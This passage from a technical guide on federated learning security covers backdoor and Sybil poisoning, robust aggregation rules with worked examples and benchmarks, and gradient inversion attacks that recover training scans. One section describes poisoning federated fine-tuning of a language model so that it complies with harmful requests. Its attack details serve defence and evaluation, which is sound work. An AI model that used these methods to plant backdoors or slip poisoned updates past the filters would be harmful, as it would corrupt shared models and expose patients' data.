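Backdoors fade as honest participants continue training, especially if the trigger resembles their own data, but one of the weaker backdoors in the word experiment still lasted more than 20 rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also says that a lone attacker's backdoor may disappear, and considers model replacement effective but less realistic. Fading would protect the hospitals less than it protects a phone keyboard whose model is trained continuously. If the hospitals have agreed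 when training will end, the attacker can wait until the last round to insert the backdoor.

A server that examines each update separately can easily spot one twenty times the normal size. Attackers can shape their updates to pass such checks, and secure aggregation makes the checks much harder because it reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

### Fake identities and coordination

In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under many identities. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) warns that this makes poisoning much worse. Using many identities also makes each update less conspicuous. If the attacker controls four of twenty participants, each has to multiply the difference by only 5, because four such updates add up to the same total as one update multiplied by 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attackers split their updates this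 way.

Fake participants can attack federated learning without any training data. In *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), each fake participant sent an update that pointed from the current model towards a model with very low accuracy, multiplied to increase its effect. The joint model became much less accurate even when the server limited the size of updates. Cao and Gong used fake participants because they considered it unrealistic to break into a large fraction of the real devices in a system with millions of devices.

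Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) explain in *Fake or Compromised?* that an attacker can use free software to run many imitation phones on one computer. They expect this to work mainly on less secure services, such as apps built on other companies' code. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri have protections against fake participants, so an attacker would have to take over real devices, which costs more. They also describe combining the two methods, where the attacker takes over a few real devices and uses their data to generate realistic data for many fake ones.

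*XFED* (2026) proposes an attack in which each compromised device calculates its own malicious update without contacting the others, so monitoring for messages between participants would not reveal the attack.

A fake hospital would be much harder to create than a fake phone, since the other hospitals would have to sign a contract with it. Shared suppliers are a more plausible problem. If one company manages the computers of five hospitals, an intruder in that company's systems could send five of the twenty updates.

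### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google Research, argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the danger by assuming attackers with implausible resources:

| | Earlier studies of attacks that lower overall accuracy | What Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Total participants | 50 to 100 | Thousands to billions |
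| Participants in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Malicious participants | 20 to 50 per cent | Up to 0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for update poisoning |

Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 per cent of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. Taking over other people's phones would require malware that avoids detection for a long time, and someone who managed that could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

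They then simulated attacks on a plain average with their own limits:

| Task | Accuracy without an attack | With 0.1% poisoning their data | With 0.01% manipulating updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Classifying shoppers | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for handwriting, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for manipulated updates. With simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each update, the losses were at most about 1 point on all three tasks.

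The plain average withstood attacks mainly because the server rarely picked an attacker. If a server picks 50 participants per round and 0.01 per cent of all participants are malicious, it will pick an attacker about once every 200 rounds. The researchers also recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model ruined in round 400 would keep its score from round 399. This is reasonable only if the operator notices the damage and has kept the older version.

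The study by Shejwalkar and colleagues covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy. They say that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with advanced defences, so their results do not make backdoors less of a concern.

The low percentages also depend on good protection against fake participants, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume and Mozaffari and colleagues find missing in some systems. *XFED* also disputes the limit on real devices. It argues that an attacker could infect a significant number through malware, a flaw in a popular application or a compromised software update, and cites real malware campaigns. This makes a higher percentage possible but doesn't answer the argument that such an attacker would have more profitable things to do.

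In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions, with 100 participants that differed in data, computing power and connections. At most 10 per cent were malicious, and the server picked ten participants at random in each round. They calculated that an attacker would need to control at least 71 of the 100 participants to be 99 per cent sure of having four of those ten places.

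Many attacks that had looked almost perfect under ideal conditions became unreliable. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, one attack remained consistently effective while three others did much worse. On a shopping dataset, one attack succeeded when malicious participants made up a particular share of the total, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text.

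Chen and colleagues did not allow attackers to scale up their updates, because they found that scaling can visibly damage the model. Model replacement depends on scaling, so its poor results in their test are weak evidence of how it would perform against a server that accepts updates of any size. Such servers may be common, since Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and their column for security guarantees includes a defence against poisoning for only three.

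### Fine-tuning language models together

Several organisations can also fine-tune a language model together. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an attack in which malicious participants replace their training examples with ones that teach the model to comply with harmful requests. They can generate these examples automatically. They then train as usual, so their updates are hard to distinguish from those of honest participants.

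*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of malicious participants on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In one set of experiments, an AI judge scored the model's safety at 76 out of 100 when all participants were honest. The score fell to 21 when 20 per cent were malicious and to 8 when half were. The model's score for ordinary conversation did not fall.

Seven standard defences helped little. When 30 per cent of participants were malicious, a simpler safety score that looks for explicit violations was 52 without a defence and at most 62 with one of the seven. Tao and colleagues' own detector, trained beforehand on examples of good and bad updates, raised the score to between 84 and 92. An attacker whose updates don't resemble those examples might still get past the detector.

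Tao and colleagues tested only groups in which at least one participant in five was malicious, so the effect of a smaller share, such as one in twenty, remains unknown. A share of one in five is implausible among a billion phones, but a project with ten companies would reach it with two malicious participants.

### Twenty known hospitals and millions of phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered projects with up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. They simulated 50 organisations in which a small percentage of customers or patients supplied poisoned data, and found no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test manipulated updates in this setting because they consider the attack impractical, given that contracts bind the organisations, professionals maintain their software, and a hacker would risk criminal charges.

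These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they don't limit the damage if one happens. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an intruder would have to stay inside an organisation for a long time, because the attacks they study continue over many rounds, but model replacement can plant a backdoor in one round. The hospitals also lack the protection of random selection, because they join every round. A phone with a one in ten chance of being picked for each round has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of joining five particular rounds.

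| | Twenty hospitals | Millions of phones |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker as a share of all participants | 5 per cent | Less than 0.0001 per cent |
| Rounds the attacker joins | All | Few, at random |
| Fake participants | Would need a contract with the others | Possible if the service checks devices or accounts poorly |
| Main obstacle for the attacker | Contracts, professional security and the risk of prosecution | The number of devices needed |

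The hospitals should therefore put more effort than a phone company into deciding who may join and securing the computers that send updates. They should also not rely on a plain average of the updates, because one stolen administrator account could be enough to take over the model.

### Whether anyone has attacked a real system

Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues name an attack on a deployed federated system. Both teams relied on simulations with public datasets, partly because companies keep the data from real systems private.

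The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could reach 85 per cent accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82 per cent because of an attack. The operator has never seen the better model and may assume that the lower accuracy is the best possible. Chen and colleagues advise operators to check both the final accuracy and any unusual swings in accuracy during training, but a backdoor that leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged could escape both checks.

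## Choosing an aggregation rule that tolerates malicious participants

If a server averages updates, any one hospital can decide the result, and choosing different weights doesn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single Byzantine participant can control the output of any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Researchers have therefore designed aggregation rules that ignore or shrink extreme updates. These rules rely on assumptions about how many participants are malicious and how similar the honest ones are.

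Suppose ten participants each send an update for one parameter. Eight are honest and send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. Two attackers send −20. The average of all ten is −3.2, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of participants in a round (earlier it was the number of scans) and $f$ is the number of attackers the rule must withstand. In this example, $n = 10$ and $f = 2$.

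### The median and the trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. In the example, the middle values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. Whatever values the two attackers send, the median stays between 0.95 and 1.05.

With the trimmed mean, the server drops the $f$ lowest and $f$ highest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping two at each end leaves 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 0.917. The operator has to choose $f$, and the guarantee fails if there are more than $f$ attackers. The median doesn't require choosing $f$, but attackers must still be a minority.

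Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate a model can be under these rules. If each participant has $s$ records and a share $\alpha$ of participants is malicious, the error with the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

The first term comes from the attackers and the second from sampling error. No rule can improve on this rate in general, and the median adds a term of $1/s$. For twenty hospitals with 5,000 scans each and one attacker, the terms are about 0.0007 and 0.0032, so the attacker adds much less error than sampling does. However, the proof assumes that all records come from the same population, as if the hospitals had divided one pool of patients at random.

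Both rules worked well when Yin and colleagues met that assumption. They divided images of handwritten digits at random among 40 machines and gave two of them false labels. Accuracy was 88.0 per cent without an attack. Under attack it was 76.8 per cent with plain averaging, 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean.

Both rules are quick to compute, but small errors can add up across many parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calculates that, under weaker assumptions about honest participants' updates, the error can exceed the lowest possible error by a factor of the square root of the number of parameters. For the digit model, which has 1,663,370 parameters, that factor would be about 1,290.

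### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.) The server gives each update a score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to update $i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the others.

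In the example, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. For an honest update of 1.0, these distances are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, which gives a score of 0.19. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.20, and an attacker's −20 scores about 2,180. Krum picks 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because attackers could manipulate a score based on all updates. One attacker could send a huge update that drags the average far away, and another could send exactly that average, which would then be the closest overall to the other updates. Krum also requires $n > 2f + 2$, so that every update has at least one honest neighbour. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to the scoring that relaxes this to $n > 2f$.

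With ten participants and two attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee also requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. The honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2 around an average of 1.0, which is a fifth, so the guarantee doesn't cover the example, even though Krum picked the best update.

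Krum requires the server to compare every pair of updates, so the work grows with the square of the number of participants. Twenty hospitals produce 190 pairs, while 1,000 phones produce about half a million. A larger drawback is that Krum keeps only one update and discards what the other participants learned in that round. Multi-Krum reduces this loss by averaging several of the updates with the lowest scores. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to pick candidates and then takes a trimmed mean of them, but it needs at least $4f + 3$ participants to tolerate $f$ malicious ones.

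### Rules that use past updates or trusted data

An attacker who pushes slightly in the same direction every round can do a lot of damage over time. Random differences between honest updates mostly cancel out over many rounds, so a server can use history to distinguish them from an attack. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) combines momentum, where each participant sends a running average of its recent updates, with centred clipping by the server.

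In centred clipping, the server starts from a guess $v$, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each participant can pull away from it:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

The radius $\tau$ caps how far each update can pull the result from $v$. If $v$ is 1.0 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the honest updates in the example count in full and cancel out, while each attacker's pull is limited to −0.5. The result is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. With a radius of 5, the attackers would pull the result to 0.

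Momentum makes malicious updates harder to disguise by averaging out random variation in honest ones. If honest updates differed only because each participant picks its batches at random, a running average that gives 90 per cent of the weight to past updates would reduce their standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.05. But momentum does not reduce variation caused by lasting differences between hospitals' patients.

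Another option is to give the server some trusted data. In FLTrust, a rule from 2021, the server trains on its own small dataset and compares its update with each participant's. It ignores updates that point away from its own, gives more weight to those that point the same way, and rescales them all to the same length. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a screening method that uses only 20 trusted examples per class. For the hospitals' model, that would be 20 urgent scans and 20 non-urgent ones.

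Forty scans are easy to collect, but a set that small could well include no children, and the server might then discount updates from a children's hospital. The hospitals would also have to agree on who supplies the scans, since the supplier would influence which updates count.

### Small attacks that pass as honest

Now suppose the two attackers send 0.7 instead of −20, the same as the lowest honest participant.

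| Rule | Attackers send −20 | Attackers send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.2 | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Centred clipping, starting from 1.0 with a radius of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.94 |

The median and the trimmed mean stay the same because the attackers' values are still at the low end. Krum now picks 0.8, which has three close neighbours at 0.7 and scores only 0.12, while each 1.0 still scores 0.19. The attackers therefore did more damage to Krum with a moderate value than with an extreme one. Plain averaging failed completely against −20, but its result is now closer to the honest average than that of Krum or the trimmed mean.

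Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this weakness into a general attack. The attackers estimate the average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$ from the participants they control. They then all send the same shifted values:

$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j$$

In the example, 0.7 is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, the largest shift that Baruch and colleagues used in their main tests. To choose $z$, the attackers calculate how many honest participants they need to form a majority. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, they need two. They can shift each parameter by up to 1.75 standard deviations and still expect two honest participants to be further out, so the malicious value becomes the median.

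Krum does even worse with many parameters. An honest update is usually near the average on some parameters and far from it on others. If $d$ parameters vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$. The squared distance between an honest update and a malicious one that is $z\sigma$ from the average on every parameter is about $(1 + z^2)\,d\sigma^2$. These distances are equal when $z$ is 1, but the malicious updates are also identical to one another, so they get the lowest scores and Krum picks one of them.

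Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories, with 51 participants, about 20 per cent of them malicious, and a shift of one standard deviation. The model's accuracy was 59.6 per cent without an attack. The attack reduced it by about two-thirds with Krum, by half with Bulyan, by 45 per cent with the trimmed mean and by 28 per cent with plain averaging.

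The attackers could also plant a backdoor. With a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations, photographs with a bright square in the corner got the attackers' label 95.1 per cent of the time under Krum and 80.7 per cent under the trimmed mean, compared with 7.3 per cent under plain averaging. But plain averaging isn't safe either, because in another test, on digits, a larger shift planted a backdoor that worked every time.

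Attackers can succeed with extreme values if the honest updates vary a lot. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers who send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is an honest participant's value but moves the model the wrong way.

### Why differences between hospitals limit every rule

Suppose nineteen of the twenty hospitals send 1.0 and a children's hospital sends 3.0. If the children's hospital is malicious, the honest average is 1.0. If it is honest and one of the other nineteen is malicious, the honest average is (18 × 1.0 + 3.0) / 19, or about 1.105. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so any aggregation rule must give the same answer in both and will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. Collecting more scans would not remove this error.

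Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, state the general limit, which builds on earlier work. They measure error by the squared length of the honest participants' average gradient at the end of training, which would ideally be zero. No rule can guarantee an error below a constant times

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

where $G^2$ is the largest average squared difference between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average. Doubling the differences between hospitals makes the floor four times as high. The floor disappears if the hospitals' data are alike. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, also show that training can reach the exact optimum if the differences are mild, or if the model has enough parameters to fit everyone's data.

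Some rules come closer to the floor than others. Allouah and colleagues give each rule a coefficient $\kappa$. The squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average is never more than $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. For twenty participants, their formulas give these values, leaving out constant factors:

| | One attacker | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 0.06 | 0.33 |
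| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| Median | 1.11 | 1.78 |

Small gaps are meaningless because the constants are missing, but the gap in the first column is large. When attackers are rare, the trimmed mean is nearly an ordinary average. The median still picks a middle value and Krum a single participant, either of which may be far from the average when hospitals differ.

### The cost to unusual hospitals

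The middle value can be a poor choice even when everyone is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with twenty honest participants. Some digits were much rarer than others, and participants held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy and centred clipping matched it, but Krum reached only 89.9 per cent, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) 82.6 per cent and the coordinate-wise median 80.4 per cent. The models trained with these last three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

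An attacker can make this worse without sending false values. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, the malicious participants all copy one honest participant, whose update is then counted several times. No filter can identify the copies as malicious, because the original is honest. When five of 25 participants used this attack and participants held different data, accuracy was 92.7 per cent with plain averaging, 91.5 per cent with centred clipping, 64.3 per cent with the median and 37.3 per cent with Krum.

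In the hospital example, rare patients take the place of the rare digits. If the children's hospital sends 3.0 and everyone else sends about 1.0, the median is about 1.0 whether or not the children's hospital takes part. The rule works as a security measure, but the joint model then learns little about children and may rank their urgent scans too low. The hospitals should record this as a safety risk created by their defence. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites research by Touat and colleagues, which similarly found that robust rules may filter out honest participants with statistically rare data, particularly affecting minority groups.

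The same rule can also miss an attack that harms those patients. *Fairis* (2026) describes attackers who keep a model's overall accuracy normal while making it less fair. Their updates are no further from the others than honest updates are, so distance gives no basis for rejecting them. The rule could therefore exclude updates from the honest children's hospital while accepting those from an attacker who makes the model worse for children.

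### Mixing and bucketing

Some methods make the honest updates more alike before the server applies its aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including the update itself.

In the ten-participant example, that means averaging eight updates. When the attackers send −20, the eight updates closest to any honest update are the eight honest ones, so every honest update becomes 1.0. Each attacker's update becomes about −4.3. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all give exactly 1.0. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing reduces the error of several rules, including Krum and the median, to the best possible order when fewer than half the participants are malicious.

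Mixing helps less when the attackers send 0.7, because their updates are then among the closest neighbours of the honest ones. Five of the ten mixed updates come out at 0.86. Mixing also can't restore the influence of a very unusual hospital. The children's hospital's update of 3.0 is averaged with eighteen others, and the other hospitals' averages exclude it.

Bucketing, from Karimireddy and colleagues, is simpler. The server randomly sorts the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies its rule to the averages, so an unusual hospital's update is considered only as part of a group. But one attacker spoils a whole group. If ten participants are split into pairs, two attackers can spoil two of the five groups, which still leaves an honest majority. Groups of three would make only four groups, and the attackers may spoil half of them.

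The result also depends on how the updates are randomly paired. Suppose the attackers send −20 and end up in different pairs. If the three honest pairs are 0.7 with 1.3, 0.8 with 1.2 and 0.9 with 1.1, each pair averages 1.0 and the median is 1.0. If one of the honest pairs is 0.7 with 0.8, the median is 0.75. Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing because this randomness weakens its protection in the worst case.

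### What recent benchmarks found

Most tests of these rules divide a standard dataset among dozens of simulated participants. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used medical datasets that were already divided among real institutions: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and images of skin lesions from six centres. The preprint reports 54,214 training runs with eight rules, in which each institution took a turn as the attacker. The attacks included false labels, reversed updates, random noise and a version of *A Little Is Enough*.

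With so few participants, several rules are unusable. Krum can't withstand even one attacker among four hospitals, and Bulyan can't withstand one among six. With four participants and one attacker, the trimmed mean equals the median because trimming leaves only the two middle values.

When a large hospital turns malicious, accuracy falls both because the others lose its honest data and because the attack itself does damage. Malkani also separated these effects by training the same model without that hospital to measure the effect of losing its data. The table gives the damage from the attack alone when the largest institution was the attacker, in points on each dataset's own accuracy scale.

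| Rule | Heart disease (attacker has 41% of the data) | Breast cancer (29%) | Skin lesions (53%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.2 | 18.8 | 8.5 |
| Median | None | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Centred clipping | 1.2 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Median, weighted by data | 4.3 | 7.9 | 25.1 |

The median looks much worse if the effect of the attack isn't separated from the effect of losing the attacker's data. On the heart data, accuracy with the median fell by about 19 points when the largest hospital attacked, but nearly all of that drop came from losing the hospital's patient data. An operator who saw only the total drop might discard a defence that had worked.

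The last row shows the danger of weighting by the amount of data. If one centre has 53 per cent of the weight, the weighted median is always that centre's value, so the other five have no influence on the result and no protection if that centre is dishonest. None of the twenty hospitals has more than 10 per cent of the scans, but one that falsely claimed to have more scans than the other nineteen combined would control the weighted median.

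Malkani considers unweighted centred clipping the best compromise. Without an attack, it scored at most 0.2 points below plain averaging on the cancer and skin data, and 2.5 points above it on the heart data. On the cancer data, though, the attack lowered its score by more than twice as much as the median's. Attacks on the skin data lowered Krum's score only a little, but only because it was already low, at 23.2 without an attack compared with 49.6 for plain averaging.

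Robust rules can reduce the influence of large institutions as well as small ones. On the heart data, they discounted the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 patients in the training set. On the skin data, the median cut the largest centre's influence to about half of an equal share, because its updates were the furthest from the rest, and the overall score fell from 49.6 to 44.3. Losing influence doesn't always hurt performance. With the unweighted median, the worst-served heart hospital did about 3 points better than with plain averaging.

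The models in this benchmark were simple, so a large network might behave differently. Malkani also assumed that hospitals report their patient counts honestly.

Operators can run similar tests with ByzFL, a free software library from the Swiss university EPFL and its French partners. It includes aggregation rules, mixing, bucketing and attacks (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025). Users can set the number of attackers and how much the participants' data differ. A sample set-up trains a digit-recognition model with ten honest participants, one to four attackers, three levels of difference between participants' data, two rules and two attacks. Running each combination three times gives 144 training runs.

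ByzFL includes a stronger version of *A Little Is Enough*. This version tries many values of $z$ and keeps the one that pushes the rule's result furthest from the honest average. In one test with ten honest participants, two attackers and data that varied widely between participants, the trimmed mean resisted this attack but did badly against two others. ByzFL therefore scores a rule by its result under the most damaging attack in the test.

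That score is still too generous because, for each attack, it uses the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations have the same weakness. The score also covers only the attacks the user chose to run, although EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without trusted data* says the library tests whether a system withstands attacks unknown in advance. In the same article, Rachid Guerraoui, whose laboratory developed ByzFL, is more cautious and thinks safety will remain a concern in critical uses for a long time.

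### How to choose a rule

To choose a rule, the twenty hospitals would need to run a trial in which the server can examine each update, since secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from it.

1. **Estimate $f$.** Count the participants that one intruder could control. If one company manages the computers of five hospitals, $f$ is at least 5. With twenty participants, the median and the trimmed mean can withstand up to nine attackers, Krum eight and Bulyan four, so Bulyan is ruled out. A high estimate has a cost too, since a trimmed mean with $f = 5$ discards half the values for every parameter.
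2. **Measure how much the sites differ.** Run several rounds with plain averaging and trusted staff at each site, and record how far each hospital's update is from the average. If one hospital is always far away, find out whether its patients explain it. Large differences are a reason to avoid Krum and the plain median, and to try centred clipping or a trimmed mean with mixing.
3. **Keep reported scan counts out of the filtering.** Malkani recommends applying any weights only after the server has selected or trimmed updates by number of participants. The hospitals should also agree on a maximum weight, because a false count can still distort the final average.
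4. **Attack the rule.** Let each hospital play the attacker in turn, and then each group that shares a supplier. Include reversed updates, the mimic attack, a backdoor and small shifts adapted to the rule. With one attacker among twenty, Baruch and colleagues' formula gives a $z$ of zero, so the "attacker" sends the exact average and the test proves nothing. Try a range of values instead. For each attack, also train a model without the attacker, to separate the damage from the loss of data.
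5. **Check accuracy at every site.** Compare each rule with plain averaging, with and without an attack, for each hospital and for groups such as children. On Malkani's heart data, a small-shift attack barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but cost it 9.5 points under the median. Decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and collect enough test cases to detect it. One region in the cancer data had only four deaths in its test set, too few to support a conclusion.

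If a project picks participants at random, step 1 also has to account for the number of attackers varying between rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes a version of federated averaging in which the operator has to state the largest number of attackers in any round. If 10 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks 10 per round, it will pick three or more attackers in about 6 per cent of rounds. A rule configured to withstand two attackers would have no guarantee of robustness in those rounds.

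The hospitals may find that every rule that stops the attacks also harms the children's hospital. Leaving it out would not solve the problem, because in Malkani's tests a heart hospital that stayed out of the project lost up to 34 points of accuracy on its own patients. The others could instead guarantee the children's hospital a fixed share of each update and limit the length of what it sends. An intruder there would control that share, so the hospitals would have to spend more on securing its computers and checking its labels.

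## Keeping participants' data private while checking their updates

The server has to see each hospital's update to apply a median, Krum or centred clipping. But an update can reveal the scans it was computed from, so the hospitals have good reason to hide their updates from the server, and the usual way of doing this also hides malicious updates.

### Why an update can reveal a scan

Suppose a hospital takes one training step on one scan and sends the server the gradient. In the simplest kind of network, each neuron in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, then adds up the results and one more number, the bias. The neuron outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

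For an active neuron, the gradient entry for each weight is the value of the matching pixel, $x_i$, times some number $c$. The entry for the bias is $c$ itself. The server doesn't know $c$, but it can divide one entry by the other:

$$\frac{c\,x_i}{c} = x_i$$

If a scan has only two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, and $c$ is 0.5, the hospital sends 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives back the scan.

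A batch of several scans is harder to recover because their gradients add up. Suppose a second neuron responds to the same scan with a $c$ of 0.3 and to another scan with a $c$ of 0.2, and the other scan's pixels are 0.6 and 0.4. The neuron's entries are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.5, and division gives 0.36 and 0.64, which match neither scan. But the server already has the first scan from the first neuron, so it can calculate that scan's contribution to the second neuron (0.06, 0.24 and 0.3) and subtract it. That leaves 0.12, 0.08 and 0.2, and division gives 0.6 and 0.4. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses a long chain of such subtractions to recover whole batches.

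### Gradient inversion, step by step

Many image networks begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same few weights to every small patch of the image, so simple division doesn't work on them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, proposed a more general attack. The server has the model, because it sent it out, and it has the hospital's gradient, $g$. It then works as follows:

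1. Start with an image of random noise and a random label.
2. Run the model on them and calculate the gradient they would produce.
3. Measure the distance between that gradient and $g$.
4. Change the image and the label slightly to reduce the distance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the gradients nearly match.

In symbols, the server looks for the image $x$ and label $y$ that solve

$$\min_{x,\,y} \; \lVert \nabla \ell(w; x, y) - g \rVert^2$$

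Zhu and colleagues recovered almost exact copies of small photographs, including faces. From a language model, they recovered most of the words in several sentences. They made the attack easier by using untrained models and replacing parts of the image network with smoother ones. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) then showed that when a model is trained with a common type of loss, an attacker can read the true label directly from the gradient and has only the image left to find.

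Geiping and colleagues improved the search in 2020. They compared only the directions of the two gradients and added a penalty, $R(x)$, for large differences between neighbouring pixels, since real images are smoother than noise:

$$\min_{x} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla \ell(w; x, y),\, g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla \ell(w; x, y) \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert} + \lambda R(x)$$

The fraction is 1 when the gradients point the same way, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The core method has hardly changed since, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). Newer attacks mostly differ in what they assume the attacker knows or can do.

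### When the attack works

Larger batches and larger images make the search harder. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit on the attack's error. Part of that limit grows with the square root of the total number of pixels in the batch, so it would rise about sevenfold if the batch grew from one scan to the hospitals' 50, or if the images grew from 32 pixels wide to 224. The proof assumes a simpler problem than a real network presents, but their experiments show the same trend. They also found that the attack does worse on trained models than on untrained ones.

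Valadi and colleagues tested whether an honest server could reconstruct training images under the easiest conditions: one image, one training step and a known label. Of five modern image models at full resolution, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost to noise. They tried only one target image per setting, and most of the team work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. They acknowledge, however, that an older network design leaked recognisable pictures from batches of 16 small photographs, and they warn that the small, low-resolution models common in medical imaging resemble those they found vulnerable.

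Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found much more leakage with their subtraction method. A server that watched without interfering recovered about 95 per cent of the photographs in batches of 128, but 17.5 per cent in batches of 256. It recovered less than 2 per cent of handwritten digits in batches of 128. The method works only if every neuron in the first layer receives every pixel, so a developer can avoid this particular attack by choosing a different first layer. The experiments used an untrained network and a single training step.

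The subtraction method recovered unusual images first, because they activate neurons that few other images activate. If the same is true of scans, patients with rare conditions would be the most exposed.

A small hospital takes 150 local steps before it sends an update, so the server receives only their combined effect. Guo and colleagues conclude that this alone gives some protection, but in their tests the amount depended on how much the server's operator knew. In tests where participants went through their data five times in batches of 16, the reconstructions scored 0.13 for similarity to the originals (1 is a perfect copy) if the operator treated the update as a single gradient, and 0.53 if the operator knew the training settings and imitated the local steps. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) also reports better reconstructions from imitating several steps, in tests with batches of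 4 and 8. The hospitals' software company wrote the training program, so it would know the settings.

A dishonest server can recover more data than an honest one because it chooses the model that participants train. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi raised recovery from 12 to 98 per cent in batches of 300 photographs by changing the biases in the first layer so that fewer images activate each neuron. *ARES* (2026) reports that attacks by an honest server usually work only with batches smaller than 64. For larger batches, it proposes a dishonest-server attack that leaves the model's structure unchanged. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because participants can detect an altered model. This depends on participants inspecting the models, so Guo and colleagues recommend that they check every one they receive.

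### Secure aggregation with three participants

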